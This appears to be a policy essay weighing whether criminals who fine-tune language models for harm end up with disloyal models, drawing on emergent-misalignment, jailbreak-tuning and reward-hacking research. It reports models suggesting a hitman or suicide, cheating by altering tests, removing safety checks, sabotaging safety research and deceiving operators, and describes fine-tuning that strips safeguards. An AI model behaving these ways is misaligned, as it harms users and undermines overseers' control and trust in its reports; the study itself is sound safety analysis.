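# Can policy count on malicious developers losing control of the AI models they train?

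## The argument that malicious developers would defeat themselves

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write prose and code and answer questions. Newer ones can also carry out tasks on a computer. Few organisations have the money and hardware to train a leading model from scratch, but changing an existing one is far easier. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, often a few thousand, until it reproduces the behaviour in them. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service but keep the models on their own machines. Others publish a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can download the model, run it privately and retrain it. These are called open-weight models.

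This puts retraining within reach of small actors, meaning individuals, gangs, cells and small firms with far less money and computing power than a leading AI laboratory. Some of them will want a model that helps with fraud, hacking or worse. Since February 2025, experiments have provided evidence that training a model to do harm in one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others. A criminal who retrains a model might therefore end up with one that works against him. An official deciding how much attention small actors deserve could reasonably ask how much this lowers the risk, if at all.

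The self-defeat argument is that malicious developers are less dangerous because the models they train for harm will turn on them or fail them. Assessing it requires distinguishing a model's operator, who trains or deploys it to serve their own ends, from its users, who talk to it. A fraudster who runs a chatbot that poses as a bank is its operator, and the people it cheats are its users. A lone hacker typing into his own model is both. A model is disloyal if it deceives, sabotages or disobeys its own operator, so a chatbot that lies to the fraudster's victims is still loyal.

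### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, to write insecure code. Their training set held 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with only code, without mentioning that it contains a security hole. None of the exchanges refers to misalignment or anything like it.

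The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on fresh requests. The team also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and which historical figures it would invite to dinner. GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each for harm and filtering out incoherent ones. Surprisingly, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, according to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that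 appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Control models trained simply to comply with harmful requests did not show it.

The effect is inconsistent. A tuned model may give a vicious answer to a question and then a decent answer to the same question. The effect was also much weaker in the open-weight model that Betley and colleagues tried, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which is closer to what a small actor would use. There the rate was around 5%. When a reader downloaded the tuned model and saw nothing wrong with it, they advised asking each question about a hundred times. Other researchers have since trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets pushed the rate as high as 40%, and that the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters.

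How the effect changes as models improve is less clear than the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 might suggest. In published extracts from a summer 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who supervised the work, says that bigger models do not seem to avoid the problem but that its relation to model strength is not well understood.

These findings don't establish the self-defeat argument, because none of the eight questions tests whether the model would serve the person who trained it. Telling a bored user to raid the medicine cabinet is bad behaviour toward the user, and a malicious operator may not mind it. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found something closer to disloyalty,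 as Evans recounts in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. They trained a model in settings where it could cheat on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat. When they then had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research. This model did work against its operator, but its training had rewarded it for defeating the purpose of the tasks its trainers set, which a criminal would not want to teach.

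### Five premises

Written out in full, the self-defeat argument runs as follows.

1. Training a model for harm makes it disloyal to its operator.
2. The developer does not notice.
3. He cannot cheaply repair the model.
4. A disloyal model does the public less harm than a loyal one would have done.
5. Enough of the dangerous actors end up in this position to change the overall risk.

Together, these five claims would imply that policy may discount the danger from small actors who train their own models, but the argument fails if any of them is false. For example, if harmful training leaves loyalty intact, the gang has the tool it wanted, however nasty it is to everyone else.

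The argument holds only if the developer fails both to notice the problem and to fix it. If he notices it but cannot train it away, he has lost some time and a little money, and he can discard the model, start again with different examples, or keep it for tasks where it works as intended. If he never notices the problem, he may still fix it by accident, provided corrective training is cheap enough that careful developers routinely apply it to every model.

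When a malicious developer loses control of a model, the public is not necessarily safer. The argument assumes that less harm occurs if the developer's plan fails, but the model can still cause harm in other ways. For example, a model that doesn't follow a fraudster's instructions and instead gives dangerous advice to the person on the line has prevented the fraud but still hurt someone. The relevant measure is the total harm to the public, including harm that nobody intended.

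The last premise concerns how many malicious actors would be affected, and which ones. Many criminals will never train a model for harm. They will jailbreak an existing model or use one that somebody else has modified, so problems in training won't affect them. And if a few competent groups account for most of the expected damage, problems that stop only less competent developers will prevent very little of it.

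The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The premises can also hold only for some actors or some kinds of training, in which case the argument justifies at most a partial reduction in the estimated risk from malicious developers.

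### Retraining a model and building one from scratch

People who find the argument attractive may have either of two situations in mind, and the evidence for them is very different.

In one case, a small actor retrains an existing language model. This is possible today, and the experiments on emergent misalignment describe this situation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans tentatively explains the effect by suggesting that the model has learned from human writing what sorts of characters exist. An assistant that is honest and kind except when it puts security holes in Python code is a very strange character. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar, so training on the bad code tends to produce that character. Evans stresses that nobody has a full account, but his idea fits the finding by Betley and colleagues that emergent misalignment also arises in a base model, which has learned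 from text but has not been trained as a polite assistant. The effect does not seem to depend on the safety training that companies add at the end.

In the other situation, a small actor trains a general AI from scratch with little computing power. Today's language models are not made that way, but some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, take seriously the possibility that a future brain-like design could be. Nobody has built such a system, so there are only arguments, and no experiments, about how hard it would be to give a powerful system of this kind the goals its developer wants. The results on insecure code carry over poorly, at least if Evans is right about the mechanism, because a system that had not learned its characters from human writing would have no villain character to adopt. It might still act against its developer for other reasons, but those would apply to well-meaning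 developers too.

A developer who spoils an open-weight model by retraining it still has the original file and can start again as often as he likes. Someone who trains a general AI from scratch has no well-behaved copy to return to, so the premise about repair is more plausible in that case. But if that AI is more capable than any human, its developer's loss of control should not reassure the public. An argument that combines evidence from the first case with the stakes of the second doesn't establish a conclusion about either.

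### Reactions to the result in 2025

Much of the first reaction was about whether the finding was good or bad news. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the exchanges in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thought the finding was "possibly" the best AI news of 2025 up to that point. He reasoned that writing secure code and treating people decently seem to be connected inside the model as parts of one central preference, so that changing one changes the other. That might let researchers get more useful work out of AI before it turns on them. He did not think it changed the eventual outcome, and he warned against overstating small signs of hope. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, later gave a similar assessment. *What about the experimental result suggesting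 good behaviors correlate?* calls the finding a minor positive update and treats it as evidence that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than expected.

This is a different claim from the self-defeat argument, although both start from the idea that good traits come as a bundle. Yudkowsky was thinking about developers who want a well-behaved model and may get more good behaviour than they trained for. He said nothing to suggest that criminals will fail, and one of his remarks suggests the opposite. He noted that the retrained models could still speak English, and concluded that their core abilities cannot be all that closely tied to their good behaviour. A malicious developer should therefore expect to keep a capable model whatever happens to its character.

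Daniel Eth and Maxwell Tabarrok were also optimistic, and reasoned much as Yudkowsky did. They thought that if good behaviours occur together, training for some of them should help to secure the rest. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind disagreed. He had already counted on models generalising well, so the only news to him was an unexpected way for training to go wrong, which he thought would make each round of alignment work more expensive. Peter Salib thought people should be worried, but that it was better to find this out in a model too weak to do serious damage. Quanta Magazine (2025), reporting on the work that August, wrote that AI seems to separate good from bad at some level but shows no preference between them.

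Mowshowitz was, on balance, among those who saw good news, but his post also warns against relying on the self-defeat argument. He wrote that anyone who releases an open model should expect someone to produce a version that obeys any user within days, and may in effect be releasing a malevolent version too. He expected some people to make the malevolent version by accident, and others to make it for fun or because they want AI to wipe out humanity. If he is right about the obedient version, criminals have little need to risk training their own models.

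He also guessed that stronger models might at first pick up the general message of malice more readily, but past some point would become more deliberate and learn that the lesson applies only to malicious code. Emergent misalignment would then fade just as models became more dangerous, and any reassurance it offered would fade too. This is speculation. The rise in emergent misalignment from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 fits the first half of his guess but isn't evidence for or against the second.

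One remark in the same discussion does support the argument. Quintin Pope pointed out that side effects of fine-tuning are hard to spot when a developer does not know to look for them. Before publishing the finding, the team asked researchers to rate a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the researchers found the real ones highly surprising. A criminal in 2024 is unlikely to have expected them either. The effect has since appeared in *Nature* and on popular podcasts, so malicious developers are now more likely to know to look for it.

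### Who has defended the argument

Nobody seems to have defended all five premises in print. The closest published argument is in *Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025). It concerns AGI, which they define as AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. They call an AI aligned, in a narrow sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They argue that operators cannot control an AGI that is not aligned enough, and so cannot use it to carry out a plan such as setting up a dictatorship. Catastrophic misuse of such an AGI would therefore be extremely hard and perhaps practically impossible.

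They do not find this reassuring, because an AGI that does not share its operators' goals might seize power for itself. They see a tradeoff between that danger and misuse, either of which could be catastrophic. They add that alignment comes in degrees, and that a partly aligned AGI might be controllable enough to carry out a single disastrous act. They also doubt that malicious designers would remain unable to control their models, since techniques that make AI predictable and useful work for anyone who can apply them, and publishing a model's weights gives everyone the fullest access to it. Their reasoning suggests that progress in alignment research would steadily reduce whatever protection self-defeat provides.

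Two informal pieces come close to parts of the argument. *To what ethics is an AGI actually safely alignable*, a question posted on a discussion forum in April 2025, describes AI as alignable to nearly every task except obviously unethical ones. This is roughly the first premise, stated as common opinion. In *Alignment to Evil*, tetraspace discusses authoritarian rulers who try to align an AI to themselves, and considers the possibility that the outcome is extinction whether or not they succeed. tetraspace then partly retracts this, because such rulers can hire competent people. Stalin backed Lysenko, whose false biology harmed Soviet farming, but he also employed the physicists who built his atomic bombs. Few gangs could recruit on that scale, but retraining a downloaded model would take them far less skill than building an AGI.

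Policy work has tended to assume the opposite. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for malicious actors having powerful AI aligned to them, and treats this as a problem for governments to prevent. It recommends blocking such actors' access to large computing clusters and limiting the open release of the most powerful models. The paper predates the insecure-code experiment, so it is not a reply to the self-defeat argument.

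## Which harmful training makes a model turn on its operator

The first premise of the self-defeat argument is that training a model for harm makes it disloyal. In the experiments so far, whether this happens has depended more on how the model learns to treat the person it is talking to than on how dangerous the training material is. Models that learn to provide dangerous things on request mostly stay obedient, while those that learn to slip something harmful to people who asked for ordinary help tend to behave worse in general. Criminals have uses for both kinds of model, but a criminal who wants to deceive strangers is rarely the person talking to the model.

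### The same insecure code, with and without a request

Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with three sets of controls. One set learned to write secure code. Another learned from the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to use in teaching. The last set learned to comply with harmful requests instead of refusing them, which researchers call jailbreak fine-tuning.

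Unlike the original models, none of these controls became broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-4.1. Across seven training runs on the requested code, it also found almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on requested insecure code still learn to write it, and do so about as often as models trained on unrequested insecure code. So a developer can apparently teach a harmful skill without most of the malice that came with it in the original experiment.

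Betley and colleagues think the difference lies in the intent the answers imply. Suppose someone asks for a function that copies a file and gets one that also lets every user of the computer alter the copy. Whoever wrote that was careless or hostile. But a helpful teacher might write the same lines for someone who asked for a flawed example to show students.

Reviewers disagreed about this explanation, as the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* shows. One was struck that training on requested code was harmless, and took this as evidence that fine-tuning in effect infers the motives behind an answer and strengthens them. Another thought the classroom setting might simply be a strong benign cue, with no inference about motives involved. When Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions in a classroom framing like the one in the training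 data, GPT-4.1 models trained on requested code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, which neither view predicts. A request for the code greatly reduces the misalignment but may not remove it.

In their replies to the reviewers, the researchers offered a rule for which training data cause emergent misalignment. All the datasets known to cause it at that point paired innocuous requests with answers that were harmful or had ugly associations. The part about associations covers an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to continue sequences of numbers. The researchers first told a copy of the model to be evil and asked it to write the continuations, so numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. They then removed the instruction and trained on the numbers alone. The numbers don't harm the user, but the resulting models still gave misaligned answers, especially when the format of a question resembled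 the training data. Models trained on ordinary number sequences did not. Whether the training data deceive the user is therefore a good guide to whether training will cause misalignment, but misalignment can also occur without deception.

### Training a model to obey

Betley and colleagues report that the insecure-code models typically still refused openly harmful requests, while the jailbroken controls complied with them but showed no similar broad misalignment. The blogger yongzx, in *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, explains why a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Jailbreak benchmarks such as StrongREJECT measure how far a model complies with harmful requests, while tests for emergent misalignment mostly ask harmless questions and count harmful answers. A model that suggests a hitman to an unhappy wife may therefore still refuse a man who openly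 asks for help with a crime.

A gang that wants help with its crimes would not want a model like that. It would train its model to comply. The jailbroken controls learned to comply and did not become broadly misaligned, so the first premise of the self-defeat argument is false for this gang.

This control has a weakness, though. yongzx notes that only 2% of its training examples showed the assistant complying with a harmful request, and the other 98% were benign. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000. Bad health advice had to make up about a quarter of the set before misalignment appeared, and insecure code about three quarters. At 2%, a model would probably have shown no misalignment on these questions, whatever the harmful examples had taught it. The control shows that a small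 amount of obedience training is enough to remove refusals without causing broad misalignment, but it doesn't show that a large amount would be equally harmless to the operator.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on more extensive harmful training. It reports that fine-tuning can strip the safeguards from models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that the resulting models give detailed, high-quality answers to harmful requests. Earlier attacks of this kind often removed the safeguards only in part or made the answers worse. The researchers also find that newer models appear to be getting more vulnerable. They advise companies and governments to assume that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and can be used for any malicious purpose.

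This twin is evil only in that it will do harm for whoever owns it. Murphy and colleagues tested whether their models complied and how good the answers were, but not whether a model would ever work against its owner. Crude sabotage would probably have shown up as poor answers, but a subtle error in a long technical reply might not have. Their results are therefore good evidence that obedience training gives a criminal a capable tool, but weaker evidence that he could trust it completely.

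OpenAI has gone further in this direction for its own internal testing, by making a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It filtered safety-related queries and refusals out of the training data, then rewarded the model for answering everything. Wang and colleagues tested the model on 44 questions, and it scored 7% for misalignment under a stricter definition than Betley and colleagues had used.

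So obedience training did have a side effect. About half of the misaligned answers recommended suicide to someone who had asked an innocent question about a personal problem. Most of the others were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. Wang and colleagues think the model probably learned this from its training, which had included cruel insults and instructions for self-harm on request. Further training on ordinary human-written data, or on examples of cheating at coding tasks, raised the model's misalignment score to as much as three times the original level, but the answers were still bad mostly in the same ways. A criminal using such a model to write malware would seldom see these answers, but might if they asked it about personal problems.

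When Wang and colleagues trained the helpful-only model on deliberately bad advice, however, it became broadly misaligned, much like an ordinary GPT-4o given the same data. Its training to obey did not protect it, and its lack of safety training did not make it noticeably more susceptible.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each one. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for wrong answers about health, law or car maintenance, or for insecure code. A score contains far less information than a written example, but misalignment still grew as training went on. This time, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Some of the models mentioned another identity in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona. A criminal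 who strips a model of its refusals and then uses reinforcement learning to teach it to mislead people combines the two conditions that produced the most misalignment in these experiments.

### Whether the operator meets the same character

Even when training causes broad misalignment, the operator suffers only if the model misbehaves toward him. The two main explanations of emergent misalignment differ on whether it will.

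Wang and colleagues support something like Evans's idea that the model takes on a character it learned from human writing. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and found ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, was active when GPT-4o read quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in a misaligned one removed most of the misalignment. Several of the other features involved sarcasm and satire, including one for sarcastic bad advice.

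If a character like this takes over the whole model, the operator will also encounter it when he uses the model. He would get bad answers and would probably notice many of them, but it isn't clear that the model would betray him. Turning up the toxic persona makes GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character, and neither that nor a sarcastic adviser is the same as an assistant that quietly works against him in particular.

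*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea of an evil character. In its experiments, the best predictor of a malicious answer was how close the question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions drew worse answers, with an average rank correlation of -0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where -1 would be a perfect relationship. The study also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another.

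Suppose a fraudster trains a chatbot on conversations with bank customers. His own requests, perhaps for help planning a campaign or fixing a server, look little like those conversations. If misalignment depends on similarity to the training data, the model will behave worst with his victims and closer to normally with him. Some of the results in *Nature* fit this explanation. Insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for the answer as Python code, even models that had seemed fine on the original questions. Similarity to the training data and the toxic persona may both be part of the explanation, since Wang and colleagues found the persona active in every broadly misaligned model they examined. But the more the effect depends on similarity, the less an operator has to fear from it in his own work.

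### Training that rewards cheating

The clearest case of a model working against its developers is the Anthropic experiment that Evans described, in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and later tried to sabotage safety research. In this kind of cheating, called reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in how its trainers score its work to collect the reward without doing the job. MacDiarmid and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2025, used the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products, and the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer.

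According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid's team tried two remedies. Further training on human ratings of the model's answers, the usual way companies teach a chatbot to behave, left the model still misaligned in some contexts. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the cheating as allowed, worked better and substantially reduced the misalignment. As in the comparison between requested and unrequested insecure code, the bad behaviour spread less when somebody had asked for it or permitted it.

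Wang and colleagues had earlier found a milder version of the same thing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, in which the assistant altered or skipped the tests for its code or wrote the expected answers straight into the program. They also examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on its own during reinforcement learning, because its grader didn't detect changes to the tests. By the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while the same model trained with a stricter grader almost never did.

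All of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen nothing wrong. On other tests, the cheating models more often gave confident answers to questions that required a tool they didn't have. They also did more of what Wang and colleagues call oversight sabotage, which means removing a safety check to do better at a goal, such as making a program run faster. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended, but the o3-mini model did not.

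The confident answers are the more worrying result for a criminal. Suppose a gang uses reinforcement learning to train a hacking assistant and rewards it whenever it reports a successful break-in. The assistant may learn to write convincing reports of break-ins that never happened. The gang would then have trained its own tool to deceive it, which is probably the most plausible way for a small actor to end up with a disloyal model. The removal of safety checks would bother the gang less, because a model that drops a check to reach its goal faster is still pursuing the goal it was given, and the gang may have few checks it wants to keep.

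An honest company with the same flawed reward would have the same problem, so this kind of failure gives no reason to think that malicious developers are especially prone to it. It does suggest that less skilled developers will have this problem more often, since OpenAI's comparison model hardly cheated once the grader was strict. But a gang with a poor grader may also discover quite early that its assistant is useless, when the break-ins turn out not to have happened.

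### Three criminal tools

Three hypothetical cases show how the evidence applies: a malware assistant, a scam chatbot, and a bot that gives deliberately harmful advice. For each, it helps to ask whether the training rewards the model for obeying the user or for deceiving them, and whether the operator is ever the user.

The malware assistant is the simplest case, because the operator types the requests himself and the training rewards the model for fulfilling them. The closest experiments are the jailbroken controls, the requested insecure code, jailbreak-tuning and the helpful-only GPT-4o, and none of them produced broad misalignment under ordinary testing. The operator might see an occasional insult or dangerous suggestion, but he would have little reason to expect sabotage unless he had used reinforcement learning with a reward that was easy to cheat.

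A scam chatbot that poses as a bank mainly answers victims' ordinary questions about their accounts, and its training rewards answers that trick them. This is much closer to the original insecure-code experiment, so broad misalignment is a real possibility. That could hurt the fraudster's business, because victims will soon stop believing they are talking to their bank if the chatbot says that AI should rule the world or suggests an overdose to someone who says they are bored. The fraudster would then have an unreliable product, but the model would not be working against him on anyone else's behalf.

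The fraudster, as operator, normally gives the chatbot standing instructions to pose as the bank, so he has ordered the lie even though the victim didn't ask for it. In the comparison by Betley and colleagues, the user requested the code and knew it was insecure. That comparison doesn't settle what happens when the operator orders a deception and the user doesn't know about it. The fraudster would be at greater risk himself if he also used the chatbot to plan his campaign or write his own software.

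Training a bot to give poisoned advice comes closest to the training that causes emergent misalignment. Its operator might want to make people ill or lose them money, and his training data would look much like the bad medical and financial advice that researchers have used. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 40% after legal advice and 51% after security advice, according to figures in the peer review file that come from later work by some of the same researchers. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a competent poisoner would prefer subtle errors.

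Emergent misalignment is most likely in this operator's model, but he also has the least to lose from it. He wants the model to harm its users and has no reason to take its advice himself. Some of the broad misalignment would even help him, although wild answers might expose the bot.

Sometimes the trained behaviour itself endangers the operator more than any change in the model's character. If a gang trained a model to plant weaknesses in other people's software and later used it to build its own website, the site would probably be full of security holes, even if the model had no malice towards the gang. The gang could avoid this by using an ordinary model for its own programming.

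### Open-weight models and real data

Training on insecure code has a weaker and less reliable effect on the open-weight models that small actors are more likely to use. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models from four families on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, running the experiment twice for each model. Only two models became significantly more misaligned both times, and three others did in only one run. The two consistent cases both had more than 200 billion parameters, which makes them hard to run without expensive hardware.

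Training smaller models on bad advice seems to cause broad misalignment more often than training them on insecure code. In the peer review file, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has misalignment rates of 18% after training on bad medical advice, 14% after bad security advice and 5% after bad legal advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a rate of 0% for the same model after training on insecure code. That rate shouldn't be applied to every kind of harmful training, but it does mean that a small actor who teaches an open model to write insecure code will often see no broad misalignment.

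The source of the training examples may also matter. Most datasets in this research are at least partly synthetic, because a language model wrote the bad answers. Wang and colleagues tried human data instead, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code and a collection of wrong answers to mathematics problems. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on some of this data, but only as its answers also became incoherent. When the researchers excluded models that had become too incoherent, less than 1% of the answers were misaligned. They think this is probably a different effect from emergent misalignment.

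A gang that trains a model on its old phishing emails would also be using human data, but people write phishing emails to deceive, whereas they usually write vulnerable code and wrong mathematics by mistake. If models generalize from the intent behind their training data, old phishing emails might do more damage to a model than honest errors do. Wang and colleagues did not test data like that.

### Few tests of loyalty

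Later tests, like the original eight questions, mostly score what a model says to a user. Schreiber and Goldstein built one of the larger ones, with 240 prompts in eight categories. Each prompt is the beginning of a sentence that the model has to finish, even in the category on authority and obedience, which sounds relevant here. One prompt is about what the model would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, and the same model trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. The difference in tone is clear, but it gives little idea of whether the model would do a job properly for the person who trained it. Schreiber and Goldstein begin their paper by warning that a defence ministry could accidentally produce a model that sabotages its systems, but none of their prompts test for sabotage.

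Two models with the same misalignment score could also differ greatly in how well they would serve a criminal operator. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that have the same rate of misaligned answers to the original eight questions, and finds that they misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-4o too. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to suggest violating someone's privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give the user harmful advice.

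To measure betrayal directly, researchers would have to give a model real work from an operator and a chance to spoil the work or lie about it, then compare the results with those of an ordinary model. The studies of reward hacking come closest. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a model that was trained on fraud or malware and works for the person who trained it.

The tests of deception offer a partial substitute. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, deception rose by 23 percentage points, more than anything else they measured. A model that lies more often may also lie to its operator. But the lying doesn't look planned. In the peer review file, the researchers behind the original experiment say it made no important difference whether they told their models they would gain points or lose them, and they take this as a sign that the behaviour isn't directed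 at any goal. A model that lies in this way is unreliable, but it isn't yet working against its operator, and a criminal who checks its work can still use it to do a good deal of damage.

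## What it costs to detect broad misalignment

The second premise of the self-defeat argument is that a developer whose model has become misaligned doesn't notice. Researchers usually look for broad misalignment by asking a model a few open-ended questions many times and having another model grade the answers. Anyone able to retrain a model can do this for about ten dollars, so the premise is weak for misalignment that appears in ordinary conversation. It is stronger for misbehaviour that is very rare or appears only in circumstances the developer didn't think to test.

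The way the effect was discovered also counts a little against the premise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* says that Betley and colleagues found it by accident, though a fraudster who doesn't study model behaviour for a living might be less likely to notice it.

### The standard test

Betley and colleagues put their eight questions to a model at a temperature of 1, so the same question can get a different answer each time. GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is needed because retraining can damage a model until it produces nonsense, which sometimes looks malicious.

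OpenAI's version uses 44 prompts from the same source. Nearly a quarter concern health, and others ask for ways to make money quickly or whether it is safe to go scuba diving without training. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the top two grades as misaligned. An answer about ruling the world can express a desire for more power and still pass, unless it proposes to get or use that power harmfully. The researchers replaced refusals and answers that were garbled, off-topic or absurd with new ones. Before calling any model misaligned, they read a sample of its worst answers themselves.

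Both teams published their questions and code, so running the test takes less skill than the retraining that makes it necessary. A developer who distrusts the grading can read the model's answers.

### Cost and sampling

Companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or part of one. Suppose a developer asks each of the eight questions 100 times, as the original team advised, and every answer is 600 tokens long, the limit that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* set in its own tests. The 800 answers total 480,000 tokens. In 2025, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens that GPT-4o wrote, so the answers would cost $4.80.

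The grader reads each answer twice. If each reading takes about 1,000 tokens, including the instructions, the input comes to 1.6 million tokens and costs $4. Each reply is a single number, so the grader's output costs almost nothing. The total for the test is just under $9. Prices have changed since then and differ between models, but even at ten times these rates the test would cost less than $90. Asking OpenAI's 44 prompts a hundred times each would cost about $48 at the 2025 prices.

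How many answers a developer needs depends on how often the model misbehaves. If a fraction p of its answers are misaligned, the chance of seeing at least one in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With the 20% rate that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, 20 answers give a 99% chance. Rarer misbehaviour takes longer to find:

| Share of answers that are misaligned | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Approximate cost |
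|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | $0.15 |
| 5% | 59 | $0.65 |
| 1% | 299 | $3.30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $33 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $330 |

Someone could download a misaligned open-weight model, chat with it briefly, and see nothing wrong. If 5% of its answers are misaligned, about the rate Betley and colleagues found in their Qwen model, a person who asks ten questions has a 60% chance of seeing no misaligned answers. An automated run of 800 answers would almost certainly reveal the problem. If all 800 are clean, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate on those questions is below about 0.4%.

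Whether 0.4% is low enough depends on what the model does. A scam chatbot that insults one customer in 300 would still make money. For a model that takes one irreversible step in an operation, the relevant figure is its chance of failing at that step, and a low average over eight questions about dinner parties and boredom is weak evidence of that chance.

The formula also covers only the questions the developer asks. If a model gives bad advice only about medicines, a thousand more answers about ruling the world won't show it. So after the first few hundred answers, a developer probably learns more from asking new questions than from repeating the old ones.

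Grading errors matter more when misbehaviour is rare. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compared its grader, GPT-5.4, with a person on 200 answers and found a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean they put the answers in the same order. Two other leading models graded a larger sample and agreed with GPT-5.4 about as well. The paper treats this as good enough for research, and it clearly is for a model that misbehaves in 20% of its answers. But if only 0.1% of answers were bad and a grader wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, then among 3,000 answers it would flag about 30 good ones along with the three bad ones. A developer could read all 33 in a few minutes, so the false flags would add a little work without making detection much harder.

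### What a single rate can hide

The eight questions give a developer a single number, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* examines how much that number leaves out. Its benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. The researchers retrained eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and compared each retrained model with the original. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

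The single rate tracks how much a model has changed overall fairly well. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset, its rank correlation with the average change in the eight behaviours was 0.84. It is much worse at showing which behaviours changed. EMERGE expresses a change as a share of the largest possible increase in the model's misbehaviour, so 0 means no change and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the original questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics answers also gave a score of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31.

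Deception is probably what a criminal operator should worry about most, but the eight questions track it worst. They account for only 28% of the variation in deception, against 79% for hostility to humans. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still have become more willing to lie. The developer could test for lying directly, but he would need to test the original model too. The eight models already gave deceptive answers on 46% to 70% of the relevant items before any harmful training, so a high score afterwards might be very little evidence that the training made a model more deceptive.

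The rate also depends on how researchers measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work by Gupta and colleagues (2026) showing that the same answers can produce substantially different rates when the grader or threshold changes. This is a serious problem for anyone comparing published studies, but it matters less to a developer who gives the original and retrained models the same test and looks for a difference.

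EMERGE is a fuller test that takes ten answers to each open-ended item, or about 32,000 at most. By the arithmetic above, this would cost up to about $350 for one model with one grader, and testing the original model too would double that. A gang with any income could easily afford this, but a hobbyist might not bother.

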